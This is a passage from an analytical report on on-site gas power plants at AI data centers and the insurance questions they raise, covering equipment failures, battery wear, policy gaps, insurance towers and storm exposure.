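In June, Cleanview had counted only 2 gigawatts running and 1.1 under construction. Thomas (2026) wrote in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* that running capacity had since nearly doubled and capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled. The published figures rose by much more than that, so Cleanview probably changed its counting method when it began tracking individual generating units. Growth has still been fast, with running capacity almost at 5 gigawatts by October 2026. In June, Thomas had estimated that it would reach 5 gigawatts by the end of 2027 if many projects ran late, and 13 if every project with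 a signed tenant finished on time.

S&P Global (2026) expects about 50 gigawatts of on-site capacity within five years but only about 22 gigawatts by 2030, equal to a quarter of new data center demand. The first figure is probably larger because it includes capacity added after 2030 and measures the plants' maximum output, including spare machines.

BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (July 2026) estimates that the grid has never connected more than 10 gigawatts of new data centers in one year. If that doesn't improve, developers will have to build 48 gigawatts of on-site gas plants by 2035 for US data centers to reach the 194 gigawatts BloombergNEF now forecasts, up from its earlier forecast of 106. S&P Global expects its similar total of 50 gigawatts several years sooner, and BloombergNEF's 48 is an estimate of what the country would need.

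Thomas estimates that about 30% of proposed US gas plants have started operating, according to Human Progress, and 30% of 165 gigawatts is also about 50 gigawatts. But that rate comes mostly from plants built to sell power to the grid. A data center with a signed tenant has a much stronger reason to finish its plant, while one without a tenant may never start building it.

SemiAnalysis's Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the market for on-site power equipment at data centers to pass 50 gigawatts a year by 2029, as much in one year as S&P Global expects in five. About 21 gigawatts are already running or under construction, so S&P Global's forecast of 22 gigawatts by 2030 looks low, though Howden's 58% scenario is still far off.

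S&P Global puts the full cost of on-site power at $160 to $170 per megawatt-hour, at least twice what large customers usually pay for grid power. At $165, the hypothetical 100-megawatt data center would pay about $145 million a year for electricity at full load, roughly $72 million more than from the grid. Thomas estimates that AI data centers bring in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, which would be over $1 billion for this site. The revenue from opening a year early would therefore cover more than a decade of the extra power cost, before subtracting the cost of the chips.

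### State rules on bringing your own power

Delaware's governor signed House Bill 445 on August 26, 2026 (WHYY, *Delaware governor signs legislation*, 2026). One of the bill's sponsors told Delaware News that it made Delaware the first state to enact a "Bring Your Own Generation" policy for large energy users. A data center can bring its own generation before it connects to the grid. It can instead connect first and build up its supply over ten years, but the grid can cut its power during that time, according to Delaware Senate Democrats.

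Accounts of the final requirement differ. The synopsis in the Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill 445* (2026) describes renewable energy that the data center produces within the state. Delaware House Democrats describe a duty to "produce or procure" enough new energy for all of a site's yearly needs by its tenth year. Under the House Democrats' description, a data center could sign a contract with a distant solar farm and have no power plant to insure. The contract wouldn't protect it from a local power cut, because buying enough energy for the year doesn't guarantee power in any particular hour.

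Other states make on-site power plants easier to build instead of requiring them. Ohio passed a law in 2025 that gives such plants a 45-day approval process with no public notice or hearing, Thomas reports. At the same time, the utility AEP Ohio began requiring data centers to pay for at least 85% of the grid capacity they request for 12 years. Quick approval helps the developer, but neighbors who had no hearing may be more likely to sue. The owner's liability insurer would then have to pay for the defense if the policy covers the claim.

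### The equipment and how it fails

Utilities mostly buy very large gas turbines, and factories have sold those years ahead. Thomas found only one data center project that plans to use them. The others combine smaller machines:

- Small gas turbines, many of them based on aircraft engines, typically produce 16 to 50 megawatts each. Hot gas spins their blades at high speed, so a blade that breaks can wreck the rest of the machine.
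- Gas engines use pistons, like a truck engine, and mostly produce 2 to 5 megawatts each. They have many moving parts, but each failure takes away little power.
- Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it. Their cells lose output with age, and the owner has to replace them every few years.
- Batteries respond within milliseconds and supply power while the slower machines adjust.

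Some of this equipment has little or no operating record. The developer Crusoe ordered 29 turbines for $1.25 billion from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power generator. Another supplier, ProEnergy, rebuilds engines from Boeing 747s. Marsh warns that refurbished turbines can complicate underwriting because insurers don't know the equipment. Insurers often exclude the cost of a design defect until the model has run for a set number of hours, which leaves the owner with that cost when defects are most likely to appear.

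Five manufacturers account for 94% of the on-site capacity whose equipment Thomas could identify, and two of them, Caterpillar and GE Vernova, for 65%. Even if an insurer covers ten data centers in ten states, a defect in one engine model could affect several of them at once, and spare parts would then run short.

| What goes wrong | Cover that could respond | Common reason for no payment |
|---|---|---|
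| A turbine blade breaks | Equipment breakdown | The insurer attributes it to gradual wear |
| Leaking gas explodes in an engine hall | Property and business interruption | Lost income falls within the waiting period |
| A ruptured pipeline stops the gas | Supplier or utility extension | The policy excludes pipelines or sets a low limit |
| The gas company cuts supply in a cold spell | Non-damage cover | The owner didn't buy it |
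| Lubricating oil leaks into a stream | Environmental liability | The leak began before the policy did |
| A regulator shuts down unpermitted turbines | Usually none | Nothing was damaged |

Fuel is the biggest practical difference from ordinary backup power. A conventional data center keeps enough diesel on site for a day or more, whereas a gas plant usually relies on continuous delivery by pipeline. An owner can store a second fuel or pay the pipeline company for firm service, which gives the owner priority in a shortage but doesn't help if the pipeline breaks.

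Repairs can also take a long time. If an explosion destroyed three of ten engines at a 100-megawatt site that needs eight, the site could still supply seven eighths of its load. At the rent in the earlier example, losing the other eighth would cost $62,500 a day. Over an 18-month wait for new engines, the middle of Rabobank's range, the lost rent would total about $34 million. A policy with a 12-month indemnity period would not cover the last six months.

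Ordinary liability policies tend to exclude pollution, and environmental policies generally exclude harm that the owner knew about or intended. Gulf News' *AI data centers drive off-grid gas boom, rivaling Mexico’s power capacity* lists fine particles, nitrogen oxides and mercury among the pollutants from gas plants. The owner knows that its plant will routinely emit them, so an insurer may refuse to pay a neighbor's claim even if the plant kept within its permit. Noise can also lead to claims. Cleanview reports that residents near an on-site plant in Sterling, Virginia, some of them a few hundred feet away, compare its turbines to jet engines.

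xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has used dozens of gas turbines near Memphis since 2024, some of them without permits, according to Newsroom America. The civil rights group NAACP has sued it over turbines in Mississippi, as The Star's *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* (2026) reported. If a court ordered such turbines to stop, the owner would lose income without any damage, and insurance generally doesn't pay fines for running them.

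Developers that generate power on site can avoid the utility's queue, but a missing permit can still delay a project. Microsoft agreed in 2025 to pay $17.4 billion for computing from the cloud company Nebius in Vineland, New Jersey. Seven of the nine planned delivery stages depended on a gas plant that has struggled to get an air permit. New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline for a 2.45-gigawatt plant that would serve OpenAI and Oracle. Delay in start-up insurance would not normally pay in either case.

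### How AI computing wears out power equipment

The grid serves millions of customers who switch things on and off at different times, so their combined demand is fairly smooth. Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues (2026), in *From Barrier to Bridge*, explain that AI training breaks this pattern because thousands of chips calculate together, then pause together to exchange results, so their power demand rises and falls together. Other customers dilute this effect on the grid, but an on-site plant may serve only the data center.

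When demand drops suddenly, a generator speeds up until its controls reduce the fuel, and when demand jumps, it slows down. Each change twists the shaft and heats or cools the metal, which can eventually crack. Cooling pumps and fans have to change speed as the heat from the chips changes, and they wear out in a similar way.

Malik interviewed more than three dozen power specialists for Bloomberg. Sources said that half the load of a one-gigawatt data center can appear and disappear every few seconds. Demand at some sites briefly rises 50% above what the designers planned for. Several people described small gas engines whose cranks had broken off. One said that turbines at xAI's Memphis site had cracked and that the site had since added batteries to reduce the strain. Andrew Cunningham, head of the hydrogen company GeoPura, reported cracked turbines at much smaller British data centers.

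Frequent charging and discharging can explain the battery failures in the same report. Suppose a site's load alternates between 500 and 1,000 megawatts every five seconds while its generators run steadily at 750. The batteries have to supply 250 megawatts for five seconds, then absorb the same amount for the next five. Each discharge is only about 0.35 megawatt-hours, but 8,640 of them a day add up to 3,000 megawatt-hours. A 500-megawatt-hour battery designed for one full discharge a day over 15 years would do the equivalent of six a day and last about two and a half years. A battery a tenth of that size would last about three months.

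This overstates the wear because small discharges do less harm than deep ones, although heat from constant use increases wear. The result roughly matches what the Uptime Institute and others told Malik, that some batteries needed replacing within months or even weeks.

These accounts are good evidence that the problem exists, but they don't show how common it is. Some of the people Malik quotes sell equipment that smooths power, and the xAI account comes from a single unnamed source. Another unnamed person, who works in data center finance, said that some sites were running only about 80% of the time. That would be about 73 days of downtime a year, but Malik doesn't say how many sites were affected.

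Engineers can reduce the swings by adding batteries, or by having the chips do useless calculations during pauses, which wastes electricity. They can also spend more time on the design. Joulent, which is building a 2.67-gigawatt campus in West Texas with Chevron, added engineering time to meet Microsoft's 99.999% reliability requirement and delayed its first power from 2027 to 2028.

The usual insurance exclusion for wear matters more here than at an ordinary power station. If an inspector finds a crack and the owner stops the turbine, the insurer may call the crack wear and pay nothing, but if the turbine runs until the crack causes an electrical explosion, the policy probably covers the explosion damage. An owner can reduce this problem by agreeing with the insurer beforehand on how much load variation each machine may take and by recording the actual variation.

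Many machinery policies also contain a serial loss clause, which reduces payments when the same defect causes repeated failures. Suppose such a clause pays 100% of the first loss, then 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%, and nothing after that. If five cranks broke at $1 million each, the insurer would pay $3 million of the $5 million loss. One Texas project plans 620 engines of the same make, so a single defect could affect many of them.

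### The battery fire in Daejeon

On September 26, 2025, a fire started at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, which runs computer systems for the South Korean government. Workers were moving lithium-ion backup batteries out of a fifth-floor server room, partly to get them away from the servers, when a battery ignited. The fire spread to 384 battery packs and burned for about 22 hours.

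Lithium-ion fires are hard to stop because an overheating cell heats the next one, and the cells give off flammable gas. Water cools the cells but ruins computers, so firefighters in Daejeon initially limited its use to protect the servers. The fire destroyed 96 government systems, and the outage affected 709 in total. About half were working again three weeks later. The government also lost 858 terabytes of civil servants' files, which had no outside backup.

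If a private company had owned the site, its property policy would probably have paid for the building, batteries and servers, and its business interruption policy for income lost after the waiting period. The files would have been harder to claim for because property policies usually exclude data, and a cyber policy might have paid only if an attack or a computer failure had caused the loss. The insurers could have tried to recover their payments from the contractor moving the batteries, but few contractors carry enough liability insurance for a loss of that size. The manufacturer would have had a good defense because the batteries were past their ten-year warranty.

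The Daejeon data center used its batteries only for backup, while an off-grid AI site has many more and uses them constantly. Meta's planned plant in Bowling Green, Ohio, includes 176 battery containers holding 678 megawatt-hours, Thomas reports. Containers can stand outdoors with gaps between them, so a fire in one won't necessarily spread to the next container or the servers. The distance between containers largely determines the probable maximum loss from a battery fire, and a developer can't easily change it once they are in place.

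### How many engines a site needs

Suppose the 100-megawatt data center has no grid connection and runs on eight 12.5-megawatt engines. Each engine is available 95% of the time and is otherwise broken or undergoing maintenance. The site needs all eight at once, and the chance that all eight are available at any moment is 0.95⁸, or 66%, so it would be short of power for about a third of the year.

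With ten engines, the site falls short only when three or more are unavailable. The chance that none is unavailable is 59.9%, that one is 31.5%, and that two are 7.5%. Together these make 98.85%. The remaining 1.15% of the year is 101 hours. For any number of engines *N*, the chance of falling short is:

P(short) = Σ C(N, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95ᴺ⁻ᵏ, adding up every k from N − 7 to N

Here *k* is the number of unavailable engines and C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose them.

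| Engines installed | Time short of power each year |
|---|---|
| 8 | 2,948 hours |
| 9 | 624 hours |
| 10 | 101 hours |
| 11 | 14 hours |
| 12 | 1.6 hours |
| 13 | 10 minutes |
| 14 | 1 minute |

To meet the usual standard of about five minutes of downtime a year, the owner needs 14 engines to do the work of eight. Some AI companies accept much lower reliability. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that many of Meta's own AI data centers aim for 99% uptime, which allows 88 hours of downtime a year, and have no backup generators. Eleven engines would meet that target comfortably. An insurer therefore needs to know how much uptime the lease promises, because with the same plant, the owner could satisfy one tenant but owe another compensation every month.

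In about nine tenths of the 101 hours, the ten-engine site is short by a single engine and could avoid a blackout by switching off an eighth of its servers. It has to do so within seconds. Otherwise the remaining engines become overloaded and may shut down to prevent damage, which can cut power to the whole site.

With smaller engines, the same percentage of spare capacity gives more protection against breakdowns. If the site needed 80 small engines and had 100, it would have the same 25% reserve as with ten large ones, but random breakdowns would leave it short of power for less than a second a year. El Paso Electric and Meta have planned a plant with 813 small generators in Texas. Nebius took a similar approach with fuel cells. Its agreement with Bloom Energy provides 328 megawatts of equipment for about 250 megawatts of guaranteed power, a reserve of 31%.

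The 95% figure may be too high. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that gas plants typically spend a third or more of the year down for maintenance. That seems like a lot for modern engines with good service contracts, but if these engines were down that often, even twelve would leave the site short of power for over a third of the year.

### Failures that spare engines can't prevent

The calculation assumes that each engine fails independently. If all of them burn gas from one pipeline, a break in the pipeline stops all of them. If the pipeline works 99.9% of the time, it is out for 8.8 hours in an average year, and the twelve-engine site would be short of power for about 10.4 hours instead of 1.6. Adding two more engines would reduce that only to 8.8 hours, and adding more after that would not reduce it further.

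If one program starts, stops and balances all the engines, a bad software update or a hacker could shut down the whole plant. The owner would have to restart the plant without outside power, which engineers call a black start. Brown & Brown report that underwriters now look at black starts, failures while switching between power sources, and common-mode losses, where one cause disables several machines.

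Load swings also break the assumption that engines fail independently, because they strain every engine at the same time. If wear tripled each engine's downtime from 5% to 15%, a site with twelve engines would be short of power for about 210 hours a year, 130 times as long as at 5%, even if the engines still failed independently. If they were all the same age and model, they might also fail in the same month.

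An owner can connect to two pipelines, store a second fuel, divide the engines between separate buildings and control systems, or buy from two manufacturers. Each measure adds cost, and together they can make on-site power harder to justify. Gallagher regards single points of failure in substations and switch rooms as especially damaging, and advises owners to test failures across the whole power system as well as in the data hall. Even a small grid connection would help, since it could supply power to restart the engines and run the cooling.

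### Two kinds of underwriter for one site

When a data center buys power from the grid, the utility owns the power stations and pays to repair them. The data center's insurers consider the reliability of the supply, but they don't cover the utility's broken turbines. Captive International, summarizing an outlook by Brown & Brown, reports that existing policies suit this division well. With on-site power, the data center's owner becomes responsible for breakdowns, fuel supply, battery fires and pollution, and usually still depends on the plant for all of its income.

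Insurers have traditionally assigned data centers to property underwriters and power plants to energy underwriters, who work in separate departments that often have separate limits. A property underwriter mainly asks about the building's construction, sprinklers, storms and the value of its contents. An energy underwriter asks who made each turbine, how many hours it has run, who maintains it and where the spare parts are. At a data center with its own power plant, the property underwriter may underestimate how often engines break, and the energy underwriter may accept the engines but not the billions of dollars of computers next to them. Some energy insurers also have emissions commitments that make new gas plants harder to accept.

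According to Captive International, Brown & Brown finds the insurance market for these combined sites less mature and more fragmented than the market for sites on the grid, with higher prices and tighter terms. Brown & Brown earns money by solving that problem, but its account is plausible because insurers have few past losses at such sites to use in setting prices.

The owner can insure the power plant and data hall under one policy or separately. Separate policies let each specialist insure what it knows, but they can leave a gap in the cover for lost income. Suppose an explosion in the engine hall shuts the 100-megawatt site for 40 days and the owner loses $20 million of rent. The data hall policy has a three-day waiting period, but the hall itself is undamaged. The power plant policy has a 45-day waiting period, longer than the shutdown, because energy insurers often exclude the first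 month or more of a machinery loss.

| How the owner insured lost rent | Payment |
|---|---|
| One policy for plant and data hall, three-day wait | $18.5 million |
| Data hall policy, with the plant added as a supplier up to $5 million | $5 million |
| Data hall policy, with no mention of the plant | Nothing |
| Plant policy, 45-day wait | Nothing |

In the third row, the data hall policy doesn't pay because it doesn't insure the damaged engines. The owner could have bought every standard policy for both buildings and still recovered only the cost of the engines.

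The boundary between the policies must also be exact. If the plant policy ends at the generators and the data hall policy begins at the building's wall, neither may cover the transformers and cables in between. If both cover them, each insurer may argue that the other should pay first. One remedy is to attach a drawing to both policies that marks which policy covers each piece of equipment. Another is to use the same lead insurer for both.

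A data center may rely on its own engines as its main power source for only a few years. S&P Global expects most sites to move to grid power eventually because it is cheaper and more reliable, and the engines could then replace diesel generators as backup. An engine that runs a few hours a month is a smaller breakdown risk, so the owner should ask for a lower premium. But if the owner starts selling spare power to the grid, it takes on new liabilities to the utility that a policy for a private plant may not cover.

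### When another company owns the plant

Many data center companies would rather buy power than run a power station. Williams, a pipeline company, is building the Bowling Green plant for Meta under a ten-year agreement. VoltaGrid, which rents out gas generators, has agreed to supply 2.3 gigawatts to Oracle. The supplier then insures the engines and pays for repairs, but the data center still loses its income when the engines stop.

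Suppose a supplier owns the plant at the 100-megawatt site, and a fire stops it for 60 days. Each day, the supplier loses $300,000 in electricity payments (net of fuel savings), the landlord loses $500,000 in rent, and the tenant loses about $3 million in sales, based on Thomas's estimate of revenue per megawatt. The supply contract limits the supplier's compensation to $10 million, and the supplier's insurance policy has a 45-day waiting period.

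| Company | Loss over 60 days | What it can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | $18 million, plus repairs | $4.5 million for lost payments, plus most of the repairs |
| Landlord | $30 million | $10 million from the supplier |
| Tenant | $180 million | Rent it doesn't have to pay, and any credits in the lease |

The supplier also has to pay the $10 million itself, because its business interruption policy covers the payments it loses but usually not a penalty it owes to a customer. The tenant still bears most of the loss, though it has no contract with the supplier and may never have seen the supplier's insurance. A guarantee such as Bloom's protects Nebius from ordinary breakdowns, but after a large fire it is worth only what the contract requires the supplier to pay.

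The landlord and tenant can each add the plant to their own policies, so that damage there counts as damage to a supplier. Naming it in the policy is safest, because it could otherwise fall outside both utility and supplier extensions. Some utility extensions cover only public utilities, which a private generator may not be. Others cover only property away from the insured site, but this plant is on the site. Supplier extensions sometimes exclude companies that provide electricity.

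The fire might also spread to the data hall. The landlord's insurer would pay for the damage and could then sue the supplier to get its money back. To prevent such a lawsuit, the companies often agree that each will insure its own property and that neither will claim against the other. Insurers generally accept such an agreement if the owner signs it before the loss. If the policy forbids such agreements and the owner signs one without telling the insurer, the insurer may have grounds to refuse the claim.

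## How insurers are providing and limiting cover

Insurers want data center business, but a single campus can now be worth more than all the premiums they collect from data centers in a year. They split the cover for each campus among many insurers and offer very little for a power failure that could hit many campuses at once.

### The size of the market

The annual estimates are fairly close. S&P Global Ratings expected $10 billion of new premiums in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Data Centers Offer a Potential $10 Billion Windfall for Insurers* (April 13, 2026). Allianz Commercial's *Data center boom ushers in a new era of infrastructure risks* (2026) puts the market at about $11 billion now and more than $24 billion by 2030. Verisk (2026), which sells data and risk models to insurers, estimates $10 billion in 2026 and $23 billion in 2030.

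The agreement between Allianz's and Verisk's figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because both may be rounding an estimate from the broker Aon. Swiss Re's *Insuring AI* (2026) gives almost the same figures, $10.6 billion rising to $24.2 billion, and credits them to Aon. Verisk credits unnamed industry sources.

Aon's larger figure of $134 billion, which The Royal Gazette reported, is a five-year total for 2026 to 2030. That explains most of the difference from the annual figures, but not all of it. If premiums grow at a steady rate from $10.6 billion to $24.2 billion, the five years add up to:

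10.6 + 13.0 + 16.0 + 19.7 + 24.2 ≈ $84 billion

A five-year total of $134 billion would average $27 billion a year, more than Aon expects even in 2030. *Time to build* (2026), a study by Swiss Re Institute, the reinsurer's research arm, gives Aon's five-year projection as about $85 billion. The $134 billion may include more kinds of insurance, but only the lower total fits Aon's annual figures.

Swiss Re Institute's own forecast for the same five years is $91 billion, within a range of $80 billion to $105 billion. More than half of that is property insurance. The forecast leaves out cyber insurance because tenants buy most of it.

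The institute also cites a "more conservative" estimate from Howden of $26 billion between 2024 and 2030. But Howden's *Re-balancing* (2025) describes the $26 billion as premium growth for data center construction only. If Howden means that annual premiums will be $26 billion higher in 2030 than in 2024, its forecast for construction alone is larger than Aon's for the whole market.

| Source | Premiums | Period |
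|---|---|---|
| S&P Global Ratings | $10 billion | 2026 |
| Allianz Commercial | Over $24 billion | 2030 |
| Verisk | $23 billion | 2030 |
| Swiss Re Institute | $91 billion | Total, 2026 to 2030 |
| Swiss Re Institute, on Aon | About $85 billion | Total, 2026 to 2030 |
| The Royal Gazette, on Aon | $134 billion | Total, 2026 to 2030 |
| Howden | $26 billion of growth, construction only | 2024 to 2030 |

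All these forecasts assume that developers keep building. Insurance Insider's *Data centre dispatches* reports that Evan Greenberg, chief executive of the insurer Chubb, told analysts not to be "overly breathless" about data centers, because energy costs, labor and supplies could slow construction.

Even the higher forecasts are small compared with the largest sites, which are worth $20 billion to $30 billion each. The loss of one campus would cost insurers two to three years of premiums from all the world's data centers at the 2026 level. S&P Global Ratings estimates that the roughly 11,000 data centers now operating are worth over $2 trillion, or about $180 million each. A $25 billion campus is therefore worth as much as about 140 average data centers, but an insurer can't spread its risk as it could across 140 separate buildings. About five years ago, Insurance Insider's sources considered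 a $1 billion data center large.

### How insurers share one site

To insure a large risk, brokers split the cover into layers, each of which pays only after the layer below it has run out, and divide each layer among several insurers. The stack of layers is called a tower.

Suppose a campus of several separate buildings has a total insured value of $10 billion and a probable maximum loss of $3 billion. (David Hayhow, who leads construction broking at Lockton, gave Insurance Insider these proportions as a possible case.) The owner buys a $3 billion tower of insurance, and a fire then causes an $800 million loss. The layers and shares below are invented.

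| Layer | Part of the loss it covers | Who takes the risk | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | First $50 million | The owner or its captive | $50 million |
| Primary | $50 million to $500 million | Lead insurer 40%, two others 30% each | $450 million |
| Excess | $500 million to $1.5 billion | Four insurers, 25% each | $300 million |
| Top | $1.5 billion to $3 billion | Ten insurers, 10% each | Nothing |

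The lead insurer pays $180 million. If it has reinsured half of its share, it pays $90 million of that from its own funds. Each of the four excess insurers pays $75 million, and the ten at the top pay nothing. Insurers charge less per dollar of limit for the higher layers because losses seldom reach them.

The lead insurer also proposes the wording, the price and how the group will handle claims. The other insurers then decide whether to accept those terms and how large a share to take. Using one wording for the whole tower reduces the risk that one insurer accepts a claim for lost power while another rejects it.

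Insurance Insider reports that construction insurers often take a percentage of the whole risk rather than a layer of it. An insurer with 10% of this site would pay $75 million if the full $750 million above the owner's retention were lost, and 10% of any smaller loss above the retention.

### Why a limit close to full value is hard to fill

The owner of the $10 billion campus might want a $10 billion limit, since lenders often ask for one. Clyde & Co report that developers of projects worth about $30 billion are seeking limits of $10 billion. Swiss Re thinks insurers can cover only a fraction of the full construction cost at competitive rates.

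High layers of cover are hard to fill because an insurer has to plan for paying its whole limit, however unlikely that is. Suppose a site with $3 billion of cover wants $10 billion. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a loss above $3 billion, and such a loss would cost the extra $7 billion layer $2 billion on average, the expected cost is only $200,000 a year. Insurers might charge $3.5 million, many times that amount, and still not want the business. If each will risk at most $500 million on any one site, it takes fourteen to fill the layer, and each receives $250,000 in premium. Each could earn far more by using the same $500 million on a lower layer elsewhere.

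The owner also gets little for its money unless the estimate of the probable maximum loss is too low. Engineers commonly base that estimate on a fire that damages one building or part of one, but Swiss Re warns that a tornado and its debris can easily cross the gaps between buildings. An estimate based on fire may therefore be much too low for a campus in Oklahoma.

The timing of construction also affects how much limit a site needs. Ed Holland, a construction specialist at the broker WTW, told Insurance Insider that the building makes up 80% to 90% of the value in an ordinary construction policy but only about half in a data center, where the rest is technology. A developer who finishes one hall at a time can move each to an operating policy before installing equipment in the next, so the construction insurers never have to cover the whole campus at once.

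### How much capacity there is

In July 2026 Willis reported that insurers worldwide could offer up to $15 billion in cover for a large data center if needed, according to InsuranceERM. That is more than three times the $4 billion to $4.5 billion that Clyde & Co gave in March as the usual ceiling for construction. Edward Samengo-Turner, head of construction at the insurance group Fidelis, had put that ceiling at $3 billion to $4 billion in February.

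The lower figures describe what ordinary construction insurers provide, whereas Willis counted the global market. The largest tower Insurance Insider reported in February was for up to $8.5 billion, which Aon had placed that year. Reaching $15 billion would probably require nearly every large insurer to accept the same site on similar terms. A developer in a tornado zone with an unfamiliar power plant can expect less cover.

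S&P Global Ratings expects capacity to fall short, while Alastair Swift of Willis says "the capacity is there". They disagree because they are measuring capacity against different amounts. Fifteen billion dollars is well below the full value of a $25 billion campus but far above the probable maximum loss of most sites. The gap between those two amounts is also why Willis warns that many buyers may be purchasing more cover than their exposure warrants. In the example, an owner who bought a $10 billion limit would pay for $7 billion of cover it would almost certainly never use.

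Both firms could also be right at different times. Insurers can fill one $10 billion tower more easily than thirty in the same year, because each tower uses up some of the total amount they are willing to risk on data centers. Rachel Turk, chief of market performance at Lloyd's of London, told Insurance Insider that the planned expansion was too big for insurers alone and that Lloyd's had discussed bringing in large banks.

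### The facilities that brokers and insurers have set up

To avoid negotiating each tower from nothing, brokers have created facilities. In a facility, a group of insurers agrees in advance to take a share of any project that meets certain conditions. Swiss Re Institute, Insurance Insider and Evans (2026), in *Marsh to bring alternative capital into data centre risks*, give these details of the main arrangements:

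| Arrangement | Stated size | Who provides the money | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh's Nimbus | €1 billion at its 2025 launch, now $2.7 billion | A panel of insurers | Construction, at first in the UK and Europe |
| Aon's life-cycle program | $2.5 billion in February 2026, later $5 billion | A panel of insurers | Construction and operation |
| FM's Intellium | $5 billion | The insurer FM, with reinsurance | FM's data center clients |
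| Marsh's Stratus | $10 billion | Investors and other alternative capital | Digital infrastructure |

Fidelis also leads a group of insurers that covers only construction. FM's offer is unusual because one insurer issues the whole limit, backed by reinsurers, so the owner deals with a single company after a loss.

The sizes in the table add up to $22.7 billion, but an owner couldn't buy that much cover by using all four. The same insurers can belong to several panels, and they won't take a full share of one site twice. Stratus may also be counting capacity across many projects.

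The descriptions of these facilities don't mention on-site power plants or lost income without damage. A program that covers both construction and operation might include a plant, but Clyde & Co say that a large power component may move a site's cover into the energy insurance market. Non-damage cover is even less likely to be included. Swiss Re Institute reports that insurers currently provide little capacity for it, or for losses that begin with damage at a supplier. An owner could therefore use a $5 billion facility and still have only a few million dollars of cover for a blackout.

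Some insurers will cover a data center's construction only if they also get a share of its later operating insurance, according to Insurance Insider. This gives them another reason to compete for construction policies, because data centers operate for decades and that share could be worth much more than the construction premium. The owner gets continuity but gives up some freedom to look for a better price once the site opens.

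### How one power failure becomes many claims

A blackout is harder to insure than a fire because it can cause claims at many sites at the same time. Suppose an insurer sells non-damage cover to 20 data centers, with a limit of $25 million each, and each site has a 1% chance a year of a claim for the full limit.

If the sites are on unconnected grids, the insurer should expect to pay $5 million a year on average, and the chance of three or more claims in one year is only about 1 in 1,000. A reserve of $50 million would be enough in nearly every year. If all 20 sites depend on the same grid and fail together, the average cost is still $5 million a year, but once in a hundred years the insurer owes $500 million. It therefore needs ten times the reserve to sell the same policies, and it has to charge for holding the extra money.

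The US market is closer to the second case. Swiss Re Institute finds that Texas and Virginia have more than 40% of the country's existing and planned data center capacity, much of it in clusters with sites 10 to 20 miles apart. Sites with their own gas plants could still lose power together, because the plants may depend on the same pipeline or on gas wells that freeze at the same time, as happened in Texas in 2021.

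Regulators can also interrupt power to many sites with one decision. Recamara (2026) reported in *Power insurers are pricing grid risk on yesterday's data* that the US Department of Energy authorized PJM to cut data centers' power during a heat wave in early July 2026. An insurer with non-damage policies across the region would have depended on most sites' generators working.

An insurer can cover a single site under several policies. Owners often insure the building, the equipment and the power plant separately, and Swiss Re warns that this makes it hard for an insurer to see how much it covers at one address. An insurer's property department might cover 5% of the building, its energy department 10% of the gas plant, and its marine department a share of the transformers being shipped there. One explosion could lead to claims on all three.

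Some of this risk is fairly cheap to reduce. Swiss Re Institute cites a study of the Texas transmission network, which found that strengthening 1% of its most critical lines could make the most destructive hurricane blackouts five to twenty times less likely. But a utility would have to do that work, and the data centers' insurers have no contract with the utility.

### Storm exposure and the new databases

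Howden's finding that 20 locations held most of the storm-affected floor space agrees with work by insurers, though each used a different measure.

Swiss Re compared the locations of existing and planned data centers with weather records. It found that more than a quarter of US capacity is in places with at least three days of large hail a year. About 40% is in places with at least three days a year of tornadoes rated EF1 or stronger, which can tear off roofing. Data centers are vulnerable to both because their wide, nearly flat roofs have many openings for pipes and cables, humidity can ruin their equipment, and they have cooling and electrical machines outdoors.

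These figures describe the surrounding area, not individual buildings. Most tornadoes are narrow, so a site in a county with three tornado days a year could easily go decades without a direct hit. But an insurer with a share of thirty such sites is much more likely to see one of them hit.

MS Amlin, an insurer at Lloyd's, found that 51% of more than 670 US data center sites planned or under construction were in states with a high risk of tornadoes, large hail and damaging winds, according to Actuarial Post's *51% of planned US data centres at risk of destructive storms*. Those sites were worth $670 billion. The same study also gives a count of 320 facilities, which is closer to 48% of the total. Whole states are also a crude measure, since El Paso and Dallas, both in Texas, have very different levels of risk.

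MS Amlin valued existing data centers in those states at almost $20 billion and estimated that planned ones could be worth nearly 40 times as much. The first figure seems implausibly low, since one new campus can cost $20 billion to build. The increase is therefore probably smaller than MS Amlin estimated, though surely still large.

Its finding on winter storms is more relevant to power. About 27% of the planned sites, worth $440 billion, are in states at high risk of these storms. Ice rarely destroys a concrete building, but it can bring down the power lines that supply it. Insurance for the resulting loss of income depends on utility extensions and non-damage cover, which insurers keep small.

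Allianz Commercial says 79% of the world's data center capacity is in areas of heightened natural catastrophe risk, the highest figure of the group. That figure covers more countries and more kinds of disaster than the others, so it doesn't contradict them.

Insurers have begun building databases of data centers. In September 2026 Verisk released one covering more than 2,500 US facilities, with each building's outline, construction, power capacity and amount of spare equipment. An insurer can load its policies and calculate what it would owe if a particular storm crossed Dallas. Verisk's list of data types doesn't include the substation or gas pipeline that serves each site, which an insurer would need to calculate what it would owe after a power failure. MS Amlin says its own database also tracks supporting infrastructure such as power generation.

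### Why catastrophe bonds suit storms better than grid failures

Howden argues that the building boom is creating unprecedented concentrations of risk in disaster zones, so it wants investors to take some of the storm risk, Willard reported. In October, Jarad Madea, who runs Howden's capital markets business, named data centers and sidecars as its main opportunities for 2027, according to *Sidecars and data centres key opportunity areas for HCMA in 2027* (Willard, 2026). Sidecars are companies that let investors share an insurer's premiums and losses for a set period.

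With a catastrophe bond, investors put up the full amount at the start. A separate company holds their money in safe assets and pays them interest plus a premium from the insurer. If a specified disaster happens, the insurer receives some or all of the money. Otherwise the investors get it back after a few years. Because the money is already set aside, the insurer doesn't have to worry that investors will be unable to pay.

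Many catastrophe bonds pay according to actual insurance losses. Insurance Insider ILS's *ILS market scopes potential for data centre risk transfer* (2026) reported in March that the first one for data centers would probably use a parametric trigger instead and could appear within two years. A tornado bond, for example, might pay if sensors on the campus detected a tornado crossing it. Investors could then avoid the difficult task of estimating what the chips inside were worth. Contents now make up 50% to 75% of a data center's value, and chips lose value quickly. One fund manager turned down a data center deal in January because of this valuation problem.

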